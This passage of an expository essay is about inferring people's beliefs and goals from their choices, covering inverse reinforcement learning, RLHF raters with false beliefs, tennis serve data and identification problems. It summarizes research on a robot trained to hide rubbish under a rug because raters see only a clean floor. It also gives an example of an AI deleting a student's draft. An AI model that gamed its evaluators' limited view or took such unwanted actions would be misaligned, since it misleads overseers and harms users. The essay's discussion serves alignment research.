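Q*ᵢ*(*s*, *a*) is how good action *a* looks to the person in situation *s*. T(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is the probability she gives to ending up in situation *s*′, R*ᵢ* is the reward for that step, and V*ᵢ*(*s*′) is roughly how well she expects to do from there on. The number γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. She chooses by the softmax rule, using Q*ᵢ* as the value of each action. Most methods of inferring goals assume that T is correct and solve for R, but Reddy and colleagues take R as known and solve for T.

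The algorithm adjusts its estimates of T and Q together to make the person's actions as probable as possible, with a penalty for breaking the first equation. It can't find T by recording what happened after each action, because the person may have expected something else. Each task has its own Q, but all tasks share the same T, since what she thinks the controls do shouldn't depend on where she is going. The algorithm could in principle run without known rewards, but Reddy and colleagues found that this usually made the beliefs too difficult to learn.

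A single task isn't enough either. Suppose Priya is driving a toy robot to the north door of a room and presses the red button. She may think red moves the robot one square north. But she would also press it if she thought it sent the robot straight to the door from anywhere in the room, and that belief fits her choice even better because it makes the button more attractive. With only one task, the algorithm can explain whatever people do by attributing to them the belief that it would lead to the best possible result.

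One remedy is to add tasks. If Priya also presses red when she wants to park the robot one square short of the door, she can't think that red sends it straight to the door. The other is to assume that her beliefs are fairly close to the truth, by requiring that any effect she expects from a button is one that some button really has. This allows her to be wrong about which button moves the robot north, but not to believe that a button makes it leap across the room.

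Reddy and colleagues tested both remedies on simulated people moving around a grid of 49 squares, each of which could be the target. Some confused the four direction buttons in the same way everywhere, and others confused them differently in different parts of the grid. The algorithm learned the first kind of confusion much more easily. Adding tasks improved its accuracy. The assumption about real buttons also improved accuracy when the confusion was the same everywhere, but had mixed effects when the confusion varied. In another test, a simulated person thought that the arrow keys set an object's speed, when they set its acceleration, so the object kept overshooting the target. The algorithm correctly inferred that this person believed the object had no inertia.

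The most direct test of the strategy was to use these beliefs to infer unknown goals. On the grid, a standard method couldn't recover what the confused people wanted when it assumed their beliefs were true, but it succeeded when it used the beliefs that the algorithm had already learned. Estimating beliefs and rewards at the same time worked better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first. But *Inverse Rational Control* (Wu, Schrater and Pitkow, 2018) did recover both at once for a simulated animal looking for food in two boxes. The animal understood how the task worked and was wrong only about a few numbers, such as how often food appeared, so there were far fewer possible mistakes to consider.

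Reddy and colleagues also had 12 people play Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The flags could be in nine places, giving nine tasks with known goals. Each person played 45 rounds with help and 45 without. The researchers compared 100 versions of the game's physics to find those under which people's unassisted play would have made the most sense. The best-fitting versions ran more slowly than the real game, and people seemed to play as though gravity was weaker than it was.

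To help a player, the computer worked out where each key press would have taken the spacecraft in the slower game, and then fired whichever thruster would come closest to that result in the real one. Players landed successfully much more often with this help and crashed much less, and both differences were far too large to put down to chance (p < 0.0001). They also rated their agreement with various statements from 1 to 7:

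| Statement | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| My actions were carried out | 4.83 | 5.50 |
| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 |
| I intuitively understood the physics of the game | 4.58 | 6.00 |
| I landed between the flags | 1.92 | 4.00 |

The second row fits the theory, because players felt that the computer was doing what they meant, but the success of the help doesn't prove that they had false beliefs about gravity. Someone who understands the physics but reacts too slowly will also play as if the game ran at a lower speed, and the same help would probably work for them. The researchers checked each participant's data separately and found the same slower game each time, as we would expect if everyone had similar reflexes. They acknowledge that people may know the real rules but plan with simpler ones because planning is hard. Asking players to predict where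 a drifting spacecraft would land, with no keys to press, might separate the two explanations.

The study also didn't try to infer what anyone wanted, so the evidence that measuring beliefs helps reveal unknown goals comes only from simulated people. With real people, the method depends on them acting sensibly given their beliefs and keeping those beliefs when their goal changes. Priya, for example, might well learn what the red button does between one goal and the next.

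### Tennis players who want to win

Professional tennis players have strong reasons to want to win, so a match seems a good place to measure beliefs. In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024) studied whether top players serve to the receiver's left, right or body. For each direction, they estimated the odds that the serve would land in and that the server would then win the point. They estimated the actual odds mainly from what happened on court, and the odds the server seemed to believe by finding those that would make his choice of serves a good way to win.

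The actual odds favored some serve directions over others, so players could have won more often by aiming differently. Rafael Nadal won 71 percent of the games he served against Novak Djokovic. With the best choice of directions, he would have won about 92 percent, at least until Djokovic noticed and adjusted. The improvement is so large because each game consists of several points, and small advantages on each point add up. A server who raises his chance of winning each point from 50 to 55 percent wins about 62 percent of his games. Anderson and colleagues conclude that the players' main problem was false beliefs about their own and their opponents' strengths, and that they chose quite well given those beliefs.

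Not every study of serves finds a mistake. Anderson and colleagues report that Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023) analyzed nearly 500,000 serves and found that servers won about equally often in each direction, as they should if they are choosing well. Anderson and colleagues attribute their own different result partly to counting serves to the body separately and partly to modeling whole games.

Even if the players were making mistakes, the beliefs we infer depend on what we think they were trying to do. Andre Agassi won 87 percent of his service games against Pete Sampras. If he chose his serves to win the whole game, the beliefs that best explain them imply that he expected to win only 72 percent. If he was thinking only about the current point, they imply 85 percent, which is much more plausible for someone who had played Sampras so often. Planning for the current point best explained four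 of the ten pairings of elite players, while planning for the whole game best explained only one.

Players may also want things other than winning. Dupuy (2026), in *Process Utility in High-Stakes Competition*, assumes that they choose perfectly and infers their tastes from their departures from winning play. A cautious serve is less likely to miss but more likely to start a rally, and players serve more cautiously than is best for winning points. Dupuy infers that they enjoy winning rallies. By this estimate, 119 of 151 players put extra weight on winning points through rallies, and ignoring that preference would raise a player's chance of winning a match by 2.4 percentage points. Players may also be saving energy. Points won in a game the player goes on to lose are worth nothing, and *Rules create unequal rewards* (2026) treats easing off when far behind as part of an efficient strategy.

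Dupuy studied a different choice from Anderson and colleagues, so both could be right. But it is worrying that one assumes the goal and finds false beliefs, while the other assumes accurate beliefs and finds an unexpected goal. We can infer what players believe from how they play only if we know quite precisely what they want, and "to win" may not be precise enough. Researchers could check players' beliefs by asking them to bet on where serves would succeed in other people's matches, since they wouldn't be tired or enjoying the rallies themselves.

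### Judging behavior before it is finished

People also reveal their beliefs and goals when they judge someone else's behavior. AI developers often train systems by showing people two clips of behavior and asking which they prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A clip usually ends before the task does, so the choice depends partly on what the person thinks would happen next.

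Marklund and Van Roy (2024) illustrate this in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* with a robot looking for treasure on a grid. In a version with invented numbers, seven squares lie in a row with a wall at each end. The robot starts on square 2, and the treasure is on square 7. The robot loses 1 point for each step and gains 10 for reaching the treasure. In clip A, it takes one step left, to square 1. In clip B, it takes two steps right, to square 4. One rater knows about the walls. Another wrongly thinks the row wraps around, so a robot leaving square 1 on the left would reappear on square 7.

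There are three formulas for how raters might score a clip:

| Score | Formula | Rater who knows about the walls | Rater who thinks it wraps around |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Σ r(*sₜ*, *aₜ*) | A: −1, B: −2 | A: −1, B: −2 |
| Cumulative advantage | Σ [Q\*(*sₜ*, *aₜ*) − V\*(*sₜ*)] | A: −2, B: 0 | A: 0, B: −3 |
| Bootstrapped return | Σ r(*sₜ*, *aₜ*) + V(*s*_T) | A: 3, B: 5 | A: 8, B: 5 |

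The partial return adds up the rewards r for the steps in the clip. A scores higher on it for both raters, though anyone who knew about the walls would surely prefer B. The cumulative advantage adds up how much worse each step was than the best one available. Q\* is the value of taking the step and then playing perfectly, and V\* is the value of playing perfectly from the start. The bootstrapped return is the sum of the rewards in the clip plus V(*s*_T), which is how well the rater expects things to go from the last square onward. For example, the second rater thinks the treasure is one step from square 1, so V is 10 − 1 = 9 and clip A scores −1 + 9 = 8.

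Cumulative advantage and bootstrapped return predict the same choices here, but a computer learning from those choices would draw different conclusions depending on which one it used. Suppose it uses cumulative advantage, has a model that includes the walls, and assumes that the rater knows about them. It can then explain the second rater's choice of clip A only by inferring that she finds moving left rewarding in itself, so it may send the robot into the wall repeatedly. The observer who concludes that the man wanted petrol makes the same mistake.

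A computer that uses the bootstrapped return can avoid this by estimating r and V separately. It can first compare clips that end on the same square, because V is then the same for both and cancels. If one clip goes from square 3 to square 1 and another from square 2 to square 1, the second rater prefers the shorter one, whatever she thinks lies beyond square 1, which shows that she dislikes extra steps. The computer can then use clips that end on different squares to infer what she expects from each square.

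In effect, r represents what the rater wants for its own sake, and V represents what she wants as a means. In Marklund and Van Roy's example, someone judging chess positions tends to prefer those in which the opponent has lost a queen. A computer should learn that this person wants to win and values capturing the queen only because they think it helps.

They prove that the separation works under two axioms. The first is that some reward function expresses what the rater wants over whole futures, so that she prefers futures with a higher expected total. The second is that she judges clips by imagining how each would continue, using a single picture, true or false, of how the robot behaves and how the world responds. She prefers clip A to clip B exactly when she prefers A followed by its imagined continuation to B followed by its own. Given both axioms, some pair of r and V accounts for all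 her choices between clips, and the r in any such pair correctly expresses what she wants over whole futures.

In a simulation, two raters wanted a robot to go to the same corner of a 25-square grid, but one thought the grid wrapped around. Marklund and Van Roy recovered the same goal from both, but needed roughly 15,000 choices to reduce the average error to about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Clips that ended on the same square made learning faster. The bootstrapped return also works if raters judge clips by the partial return, because the computer can then set V to zero everywhere. But if raters judge by cumulative advantage and have false beliefs about the world, none of the three formulas reliably recovers what they want.

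The theorem covers false beliefs about what would happen after the clip, but not false beliefs about what the clip shows. If the rater thinks the treasure is gold when it is painted lead, her mistake goes into r, and the computer will infer that she wants painted lead. Daniel's false belief about Marcus's character would cause the same problem. As stated, the theorem also requires the rater to believe that where a clip ends makes no difference in the very long run. That excludes someone who thinks that one of the clips leaves the robot stuck in a pit forever. The rater's beliefs can be separated from her goals because a clip shows outcomes as well as actions, and she sees those outcomes correctly.

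### What raters think the machine can do

A rater's expectations also depend on how competent she thinks the machine is. Suppose a self-driving car can take a short road along the edge of a cliff or a longer road inland. A rater who thinks the car drives perfectly will prefer the cliff road. If developers train the car on her choice and it turns out to be a mediocre driver, it may go over the edge. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, propose that raters choose between clips by the softmax rule, giving each clip σ this score:

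S(σ) = Σ γ*ᵗ* × A^belief(*sₜ*, *aₜ*)

A^belief measures how much better or worse each action is than the machine's usual behavior, assuming the machine behaves as well as the rater thinks it does. The formula for cumulative advantage instead compares each action with perfect behavior.

Dandekar and colleagues also prove a limit on how much harm a false belief about the machine can do. The ideal belief is whichever one would lead raters to make the choices that train the best machine, given the clips they have to compare. If a rater's estimate of the value of one action in one situation differs from this ideal by δ, the trained machine's expected total reward falls short of the best achievable by at most δ / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. The mistake changes what the machine does only in that situation, so the machine loses at most δ each time it comes up. Even if it comes up at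 every step, the discounted losses add up to at most δ / (1 − γ). With δ = 2 and γ = 0.9, the shortfall is at most 20. With γ = 0.99, the limit is 200, so it guarantees little in long tasks.

The proof assumes that raters compare single steps and never choose at random, and that the machine stores a separate decision for each situation and follows every preference. A simulation relaxed the last of these assumptions. In it, the machine sometimes moved at random near a cliff, and some simulated raters knew how often this happened while others were wrong about it. Correct beliefs gave the best results in three of the four cases. In the fourth, the machine moved at random 10 percent of the time, and it earned a higher average reward when raters thought it never moved at random (3.11) than when they knew the true rate (1.47).

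Dandekar and colleagues tested whether real people's choices depend on such beliefs by randomly assigning 259 people to three groups. One group watched a video of a self-driving car driving well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and the third watched neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. All the clips showed legal driving, but one in each pair was faster and the other more cautious. For example, the car might overtake a slow driver in one clip and stay behind in the other.

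The researchers removed people who failed attention checks and evened up the groups, leaving 46 people in each. Those who had seen the crashes preferred more cautious driving than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. In random pairs with one person from each of these two groups, the person who had seen the crashes would prefer the more cautious driving 31 percentage points more often than the reverse. Neither group differed detectably from the people who had seen no video.

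Besides changing people's beliefs about the car, the crashes may have made them more anxious about accidents in general, and so more cautious about any driver. People who had seen the crashes did make more critical comments about the car's skills, but that shows only that their beliefs changed, not that those beliefs changed their choices. A group that watched crashes involving a different car would help separate the two explanations. The researchers also dropped nearly half of the people they recruited and used only the answers that people were extremely confident in, which could be a problem if the videos affected confidence.

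Dandekar and colleagues suggest showing raters a fair sample of what the machine currently does before asking for their preferences. This seems sensible even if the effect is small, and it is much easier than inferring everyone's beliefs afterwards. If it works, raters' choices will reflect what they want from a machine with roughly the abilities this one has. Showing them only its best work would give them a new false belief.

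### Raters who miss part of what happened

Marklund and Van Roy's theorem assumes that the rater sees what the robot did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies raters who see only part of it. Training can then reward the robot for making the visible part look good, even when what happened was bad.

Suppose a woman watches a cleaning robot through a camera and sees that the floor is clear. The robot may have put the rubbish in the bin, which she values at 10, or pushed it under the rug, which she values at −10. She is 90 percent sure that it used the bin, so she scores the clip 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10, or 8. She would give the same score if the robot had used the rug, because she would see the same clear floor. A program that infers her values from her scores and the robot's actual actions, without accounting for what she could see, would conclude that she likes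 both equally, and the robot would then use the rug if that were quicker.

If the computer has a measure of how sure she was, it can do better. It can work out that 0.9 times the value of the bin plus 0.1 times the value of the rug is 8. More than one pair of values fits that equation, including 10 and −10, and 8 and 8. A second clip in which someone lifts the rug would settle which pair is right, since she would give that clip −10. But the computer still needs the right figure for her confidence. If it used 50 percent instead of 90, it would calculate that she values the bin at 26.

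Later work has looked at other kinds of missing information. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) describes a study by Kausik and colleagues (2024) in which everyone can see the situation, but people's feedback also depends on a hidden internal state. Zolnouri and Cayci study a computer that has incomplete information about the situation. For example, it might receive only what a user types and clicks, and have to estimate the user's goals and beliefs with an imperfect model. Each estimate builds on the last, so errors could grow over time. Zolnouri and Cayci prove that the expected error stays limited if the hidden situation changes in a way that soon makes its earlier states irrelevant. They summarize this condition with a number that must be below 1. If it is 0.8, the expected error never exceeds five times the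 limit on what one step can add.

That result helps when the computer is the one missing information. In the case of the rug, the computer may have a perfect record of where the rubbish went but not know where the woman thought it went. To separate what she wants from what she missed, the computer has to know what the camera showed her and what she assumed about what it didn't show.

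## When behavior fits several combinations of belief and preference

We often can't tell from choices alone what people want and what they assume, even in cases much simpler than the one with the rug. Suppose Irene and Colin both walk to the same restaurant without booking. Irene thinks she has a 0.5 chance of getting a table, and dinner there is worth 10 to her. Colin is certain of getting one, and dinner is worth 5 to him. If a wasted walk is worth 0, going out has an expected utility of 5 for each of them (0.5 × 10 and 1 × 5). Both go out if an evening at home is worth 4 to them, and both stay in if it is worth 6. Under the softmax rule they would also go out equally often, because the rule depends only on expected utility.

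Economists call this an identification problem. Even unlimited data of this kind would fit more than one combination of beliefs and preferences. Someone who knew that most of the neighborhood was overconfident about tables could still make a good guess about Colin, but the guess would depend on that knowledge. Watching him for another fifty Saturdays wouldn't improve it unless something changed.

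### Counting the unknowns

The problem gets worse as the number of situations and possible actions grows. Rawat and Rust compare how many numbers an observer gets from behavior with how many the observer would need. If there are |S| situations and |A| possible actions in each, it takes |S|(|A| − 1) numbers to describe how often the person takes each action, because the probabilities in each situation add up to one and the last can be worked out from the others. It takes 1 + |S|(|A| − 1) + |S|²|A| numbers to describe the discount factor, the rewards and the person's beliefs about what each action leads to. With 10 situations and 3 actions, the observer has 20 numbers from which to work out 321.

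The count is a little rough because it assumes that one reward in each situation is already known and leaves out the requirement that the person's probabilities add up to one. A stricter count gives 301, which is no better.

Knowing the person's beliefs removes most but not all of the unknowns. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) assume that the observer and the person both know the discount factor and what every action does. In the example, 30 rewards are still unknown and behavior still provides only 20 numbers, which leaves 10 numbers undetermined, one for each situation. Cao and colleagues prove that whatever figures the observer chooses for how good it is to be in each situation, exactly one reward function fits both those figures and the behavior.

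### The street or the bakery

Mina turns left out of her front door on 88 percent of mornings, toward a bakery. On the other mornings she turns right, toward nothing in particular. Under the softmax rule with a scale of 1, turning left must be worth about 2 more to her than turning right. Perhaps a pastry is worth 2 to her and she doesn't care which way she walks. Or perhaps walking down the left-hand street is worth 2 to her because it's pretty, and she doesn't care about the pastry. Her behavior doesn't show whether she wants to turn left as a means or for its own sake.

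There is a general recipe for moving value around like this without changing what anyone does, which computer scientists call reward shaping:

r*ₕ*(*s*, *a*) = r(*s*, *a*) + γ Σ T(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × h(*s*′) − h(*s*)

Here r is the original reward, γ is the discount factor, and T is the probability that action *a* leads from situation *s* to situation *s*′. The function h can be any assignment of numbers to situations. In effect, the person gains h on arriving in a situation and loses it on leaving. Over a whole journey these gains and losses cancel, except for the one at the starting point, which is the same whatever the person does. Without discounting, setting h to 2 at the bakery and 0 everywhere else turns Mina from a lover of pastries into a lover of the street, because it adds 2 to the reward for walking left and subtracts 2 from the reward for eating the pastry.

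An observer can even explain everything a person does with the reward log π(*a* | *s*), the logarithm of how often the person takes action *a* in situation *s*. For Mina, this reward is −0.13 for turning left and −2.12 for turning right, again a difference of about 2. Rawat and Rust call this the trivial estimator. It amounts only to the claim that people do things because they like doing them, so it fits any behavior perfectly.

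Problems arise when something changes, and people mostly infer rewards to predict what will happen then. Rawat and Rust describe economists who worked out what Danish car buyers wanted in order to predict the effects of cutting a very high new-car tax that had hardly varied. Suppose Mina knows that her bakery has moved to the right-hand street. She will now turn right on 88 percent of mornings if she wants pastries, but she will keep turning left if she likes the left-hand street. Both rewards fitted every morning before the move, but the shaping cancels only if turning left leads to the bakery.

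Other predictions don't depend on which account is right. If a friend whose company was worth 1 to Mina offered to join her on the left-hand street, she would turn left about 95 percent of the time on either account. Rawat and Rust cite proofs that some important kinds of prediction hold even when the rewards remain uncertain. They also report that models of this type, fitted to the control group in a field experiment, have accurately predicted how the treatment group would behave. Inferring preferences is therefore still worthwhile despite the identification problem, but it matters which changes a particular prediction depends on.

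### When the way of choosing is unknown too

An observer who watched Mina after the bakery moved could at least assume that she acts sensibly on what she wants. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It defines a planner as whatever turns a person's wants into behavior, including all the person's biases and false beliefs. It then proves that for any behavior and any reward function, some planner produces that behavior from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because one possible planner produces the behavior whatever the person wants.

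Here are some of the pairs that fit the man who took the glass of petrol:

| What he wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| Gin | Sensibly, but he thinks the petrol is gin |
| Petrol | Sensibly, and he knows what it is |
| To take the left glass | He does whatever he wants most at that moment |
| Nothing at all | He takes the left glass regardless |
| Not to take the left glass | He does whatever he wants least at that moment |
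| To avoid gin | He thinks the petrol is gin, and picks whatever looks worst |

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out the bottom half of the table, which most people would reject as far-fetched. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Anyone with a planner and a reward that fit the behavior can easily calculate the behavior from them, so no such pair can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behavior. "He takes the left glass regardless" is barely longer than that description. A sensible account of a real person would have to be much longer, because it must state how strongly each bias affects each choice. For instance, it would have to explain why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

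Simplicity is even less help in ruling out the last row, which reverses both the wants and the way of choosing in the first row. The reversal adds little more than two minus signs to the program, so a rule that favors short programs can't distinguish what people want from the exact opposite. More observation wouldn't help either, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

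One objection is that a program's length depends on the computer language, so somebody could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is one character long. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and also that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. But anyone designing such a language would already need to know the right explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann's claim that sensible explanations are long is more open to challenge, because they offer it only as a conjecture. They support it by noting that people from different cultures explain the same behavior differently, and that thousands of years of thinking about human rationality haven't produced a simple theory. A short, accurate theory of human error would refute the conjecture, but it wouldn't rule out the last row, because the argument about minus signs doesn't depend on the conjecture.

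People do work out what other people want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observing behavior alone, which they call normative assumptions. Even a fairly weak one seems to rule out a lot. If we assume that people tend to do what they expect will get them what they want, we can eliminate the bottom three rows of the table, which makes the theorem less alarming than it sounds. But this assumption doesn't rule out the gin-lover, the petrol-wanter or the man who just likes taking the left glass, and those are the explanations an onlooker would seriously want to choose between.

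Looking inside a person's head might help when their behavior fits several combinations of belief and preference. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, kings over tens, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens. He has been playing very confidently, and Alice calls his bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that he probably can't beat her. Or she may be attracted to him, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have decided from his manner that he must have the tens. Her wants and beliefs are opposite in the two cases, but she makes the same call.

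If we could read the procedure Alice was following, and it estimated her chance of winning from the cards and called when that chance was above half, we would conclude that she wanted the money. Reading it would require knowing which part represented the cards and which represented Bob's manner. That is easy in a labeled computer program and very hard in a brain. It would be much easier to watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's hand.

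### What each remedy assumes

Economists usually deal with the problem by assuming people's beliefs are correct. Suppose people who turn up at the restaurant without booking get a table half the time. An economist who assumes the neighbors know this will conclude that dinner is worth 10 to each of them, which is right for Irene but twice the true figure for Colin. The assumption is especially unhelpful for studying misinformed desires because it rules them out.

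Manski argues in *Measuring Expectations* (2004) that such assumptions about people's beliefs "often are implausible in the extreme". A teenager deciding whether to stay in education would need to know how much education raises earnings, and labor economists with far more data still disagree about that. Neither can see what the people who left school would have earned if they had stayed. Manski also shows how a wrong assumption about beliefs can lead to a wrong conclusion about what people want. If young people ignore their own ability when they estimate what education will earn them, a researcher who assumes that they allow for it may conclude that they don't care about earnings.

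Cao and colleagues showed that even with correct beliefs, one unknown remains for each situation. The observer can remove these unknowns by assuming the value of one action in every situation. In the example with 10 situations, that leaves 20 unknown rewards and 20 numbers to find them from. Rawat and Rust describe a study of people reading serialized fiction in which Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026) assumed that giving up on a story was worth zero. That seems reasonable, because readers who quit neither pay for the next episode nor read it. But an analyst who assumed that eating a pastry was worth zero to Mina would fit her morning behavior perfectly and conclude that she loves the street.

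We can also learn what Mina wants by watching her in two different environments. Let *L* be how much more she enjoys the left-hand street than the right-hand one, and *B* the value she places on the bakery. While the bakery is on the left, her choices imply that *L* + *B* = 2. If she switches to the right after it moves, they imply that *L* − *B* = −2. The only solution is *L* = 0 and *B* = 2, so she wants the pastries. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments are enough in general to determine every reward, except for a constant added to all of them, which doesn't affect behavior. The environments must differ enough that any other change in the rewards would alter behavior in at least one of them.

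A small difference may satisfy the theorem and still be of little practical use. If the bakery stays where it is but starts closing without warning on 5 percent of mornings, the second equation becomes *L* + 0.95*B* = 1.9. If the observer's estimate of that 1.9 is off by as much as 0.1, the answer for *B* could be anything from 0 to 4.

This remedy also assumes that the person knows what has changed. If Mina hasn't heard that the bakery has moved, she keeps turning left, and an observer who thinks she has heard will write *L* − *B* = 2. The solution is then *L* = 2 and *B* = 0, so the observer mistakes her false belief about the bakery for a love of the street.

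### Asking people what they believe

Manski recommends asking people for their beliefs as probabilities, and illustrates the need for this with the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, offers to share a sum of money. If the other player accepts, they divide it that way, and if not, neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half, and experimental economists have taken this as evidence that people care about fairness. But a selfish proposer might also offer half, for fear that the other player would refuse anything less. With $12 to share, these are the best offers for six kinds of proposer:

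| What the proposer expects | Selfish proposer | Fair proposer |
|---|---|---|
| Even an offer of nothing has a 50 percent chance, and $6 is certain to succeed | $3 | $6 |
| An offer of nothing is sure to fail, and $6 is certain to succeed | $6 | $6 |
| An offer of nothing is sure to fail, and only the whole $12 is certain to succeed | $6 | $8 |

Four of the six proposers offer $6. Asking them what they expected would reveal the preferences of two of them. A proposer who offers $6 must be fair if he has the expectations in the top row, and selfish if he has those in the bottom row. In the middle row, fair and selfish proposers hold the same beliefs and make the same offer, so even an honest answer wouldn't tell them apart. To do that, someone would have to change what the proposer expects, for example by announcing that the other player has to accept any offer.

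Economists were long reluctant to ask people about their beliefs, preferring to trust what people do over what they say. Manski looked for a scientific basis for this attitude and found very little. People are as willing to give a percentage as to answer an ordinary survey question on the same subject, and they use the whole scale from 0 to 100, usually rounding to the nearest 5. Percentages also avoid the problem that one person's "fairly likely" may be another's "not too likely". In the 1960s, the economist Thomas Juster found that consumers' stated probabilities of buying things predicted their purchases better than yes-or-no answers did.

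Asking works only if people have a definite belief and are willing to reveal it. For people who are unsure, Manski suggests asking for a range of probabilities, so that they don't have to invent a precise one. The onlooker also has to think of the right question, which is a more awkward problem, since few hosts would think to ask a guest how likely he thinks it is that his glass contains gin.

### Telling people the truth and watching

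If the onlooker knows the truth, telling the person may be easier than asking. Suppose a friend tells both neighbors that only half the people who turn up without booking get a table. An evening at home is still worth 4 to each. Irene goes out as before, but going is now worth only 2.5 to Colin, so he stays in. The friend doesn't need to know what either of them believed beforehand.

The same approach works on the man with the two glasses. In the version where only one man in a hundred would mistake the petrol for gin, his taking the petrol left a 33 percent chance that he was a gin-lover. The host now tells him that the glass contains petrol, and he puts it down and takes the water. As when he smelled the glass for himself, a gin-lover would almost certainly switch and a petrol-wanter would do so only with probability 0.018, which gives the same 96 percent:

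P(gin-lover | takes the water) = (0.33 × 1) / (0.33 × 1 + 0.67 × 0.018) = 0.33 / 0.342 = 0.96

That calculation takes for granted that the man believed the host, and that hearing the truth changed nothing except his belief about the glass. Here is how the probability that he is a gin-lover varies with these assumptions:

| How men respond to being told | If he takes the water | If he keeps the petrol |
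|---|---|---|
| All of them believe the host | 96% | under 0.01% |
| One in five doesn't believe the host | 96% | 9% |
| None of them believes the host | 33% | 33% |
| All believe the host, but half the petrol-wanters take the water out of embarrassment | 50% | under 0.01% |

If the man switches, a little disbelief hardly matters, because someone who ignored the warning would have had no reason to switch. Disbelief matters much more if he keeps the petrol, since he may want gin and think the host is joking. Embarrassment isn't a problem if he keeps the petrol, but it makes switching very weak evidence that he wanted gin, because a man who wanted petrol might be too embarrassed to drink it in front of a host who has just pointed it out. Allcott and Taubinsky had a similar worry that people might choose fluorescent bulbs to please the researchers. The host could deal with both problems by letting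 the man smell the glass and then leaving him alone to choose.

The host can also correct only the mistakes he knows about. A man who thinks petrol is good for the digestion may believe the host that the glass contains petrol and still drink it, just as someone who simply wants to drink petrol would.

### Predicting choices in new circumstances

New information reveals what people want only if the observer can work out what they will believe after learning it. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) show that this can be difficult with AI systems, even when the observer knows the system's goal. They assume that the system chooses whatever its model of the world implies is best, and that its expectations about the effects of its decisions are correct in the setting where it was trained.

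In their example, a medical system chooses between two treatments, A and B. In training, 40 percent of patients have good blood pressure. B works for all of those patients and A for half of them, and each treatment works for a third of the rest. The system then has to treat people who are also taking a drug that gives everybody good blood pressure. B might seem the obvious choice, but people who naturally have good blood pressure may be fitter in other ways too. Bellot and colleagues give two models of how the treatments work, both of which fit the training data exactly:

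| Patients who do well | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| In training, on either model | 40% | 60% |
| With the drug, if the fitness model is right in its original form | 20% | 80% |
| With the drug, if the alternative model is right | 80% | 40% |

An observer who has seen only the training data can't tell which of these models the system has learned, and so can't predict which treatment it will choose.

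Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule a decision out. The drug changes nothing for the 40 percent of patients whose blood pressure was already good, so B must work for at least those patients. A works for half of them, or 20 percent of all patients, and might also work for all of the 60 percent whose blood pressure the drug changes, for a maximum of 80 percent. Since 80 is more than 40, the system could expect A to be better without contradiction. If 90 percent of patients had good blood pressure to begin with, B would work for at least 90 percent and A for at most 55, so the observer could be sure that the system wouldn't choose A. Predictions are therefore safest when the new circumstances were already common in the old environment. Watching the system in several environments can also narrow the possibilities.

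If the observer doesn't know the system's goal either, and can't assume anything about how it relates to the goal the developers intended, then behavior in training rules out nothing. The same is true if the system learns only that its patients' blood pressure will differ in some way, but not how. Specific information about the new patients can make the system more predictable. A host who says only "I wouldn't drink that if I were you" has a similar problem. The man may now think the glass holds petrol or somebody else's gin, and if he takes the water, it will be hard to say why.

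## When the model of the person is wrong

An onlooker who hasn't considered the right explanation can be certain of a wrong one. This is worse than being undecided between two explanations, because an undecided onlooker at least knows there is an alternative. For example, the observer who assumed that people always know what they are drinking was almost certain that the man who took the petrol wanted petrol.

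Statisticians call it misspecification when the assumed model of how a person decides doesn't match how the person really decides. Under Bayes' theorem, the probabilities of the explanations being considered always add up to 100 percent, even if all of those explanations are bad. More data may make things worse, because the least bad explanation will look more and more certain.

### One missed deadline, five explanations

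*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. She probably underestimated the work, as people often do. But a model that treats all mistakes as random noise can't distinguish this from the possibility that she overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later. A model that explains mistakes only by temptation might infer that she enjoys writing through the night. Shah and colleagues point out that an AI system with this model might delete her draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

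Other stories could also end with a late paper:

| Real cause | What happened | What a model without this cause might conclude |
|---|---|---|
| False belief | She thought the paper would take two weeks, and it took five | She likes working all night, or didn't mind being late |
| Temptation | She kept putting it off for an evening of television | She cares more about television than about the paper |
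| Shallow planning | She never thought ahead to the figures, which needed data from a colleague who was on holiday | She thought the colleague was at work |
| A slip | She finished on time but attached the wrong file | She wanted to submit the old draft |
| A changing desire | She lost interest in the topic halfway through | She never much wanted to publish it |

If the model contains only beliefs and wants, anyone using it has to explain the late paper by adjusting one or the other. Either adjustment can mislead someone who wants to help. Telling the student that her colleague is away won't help if she already knew and just didn't think about it in time.

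An observer who knows what kind of mistake someone makes can sometimes learn more from that person than from a perfectly rational one. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, illustrate this with a person near a dangerous hole and two rewards. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so her path doesn't show which she prefers. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger one.

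### Two verdicts on the same move

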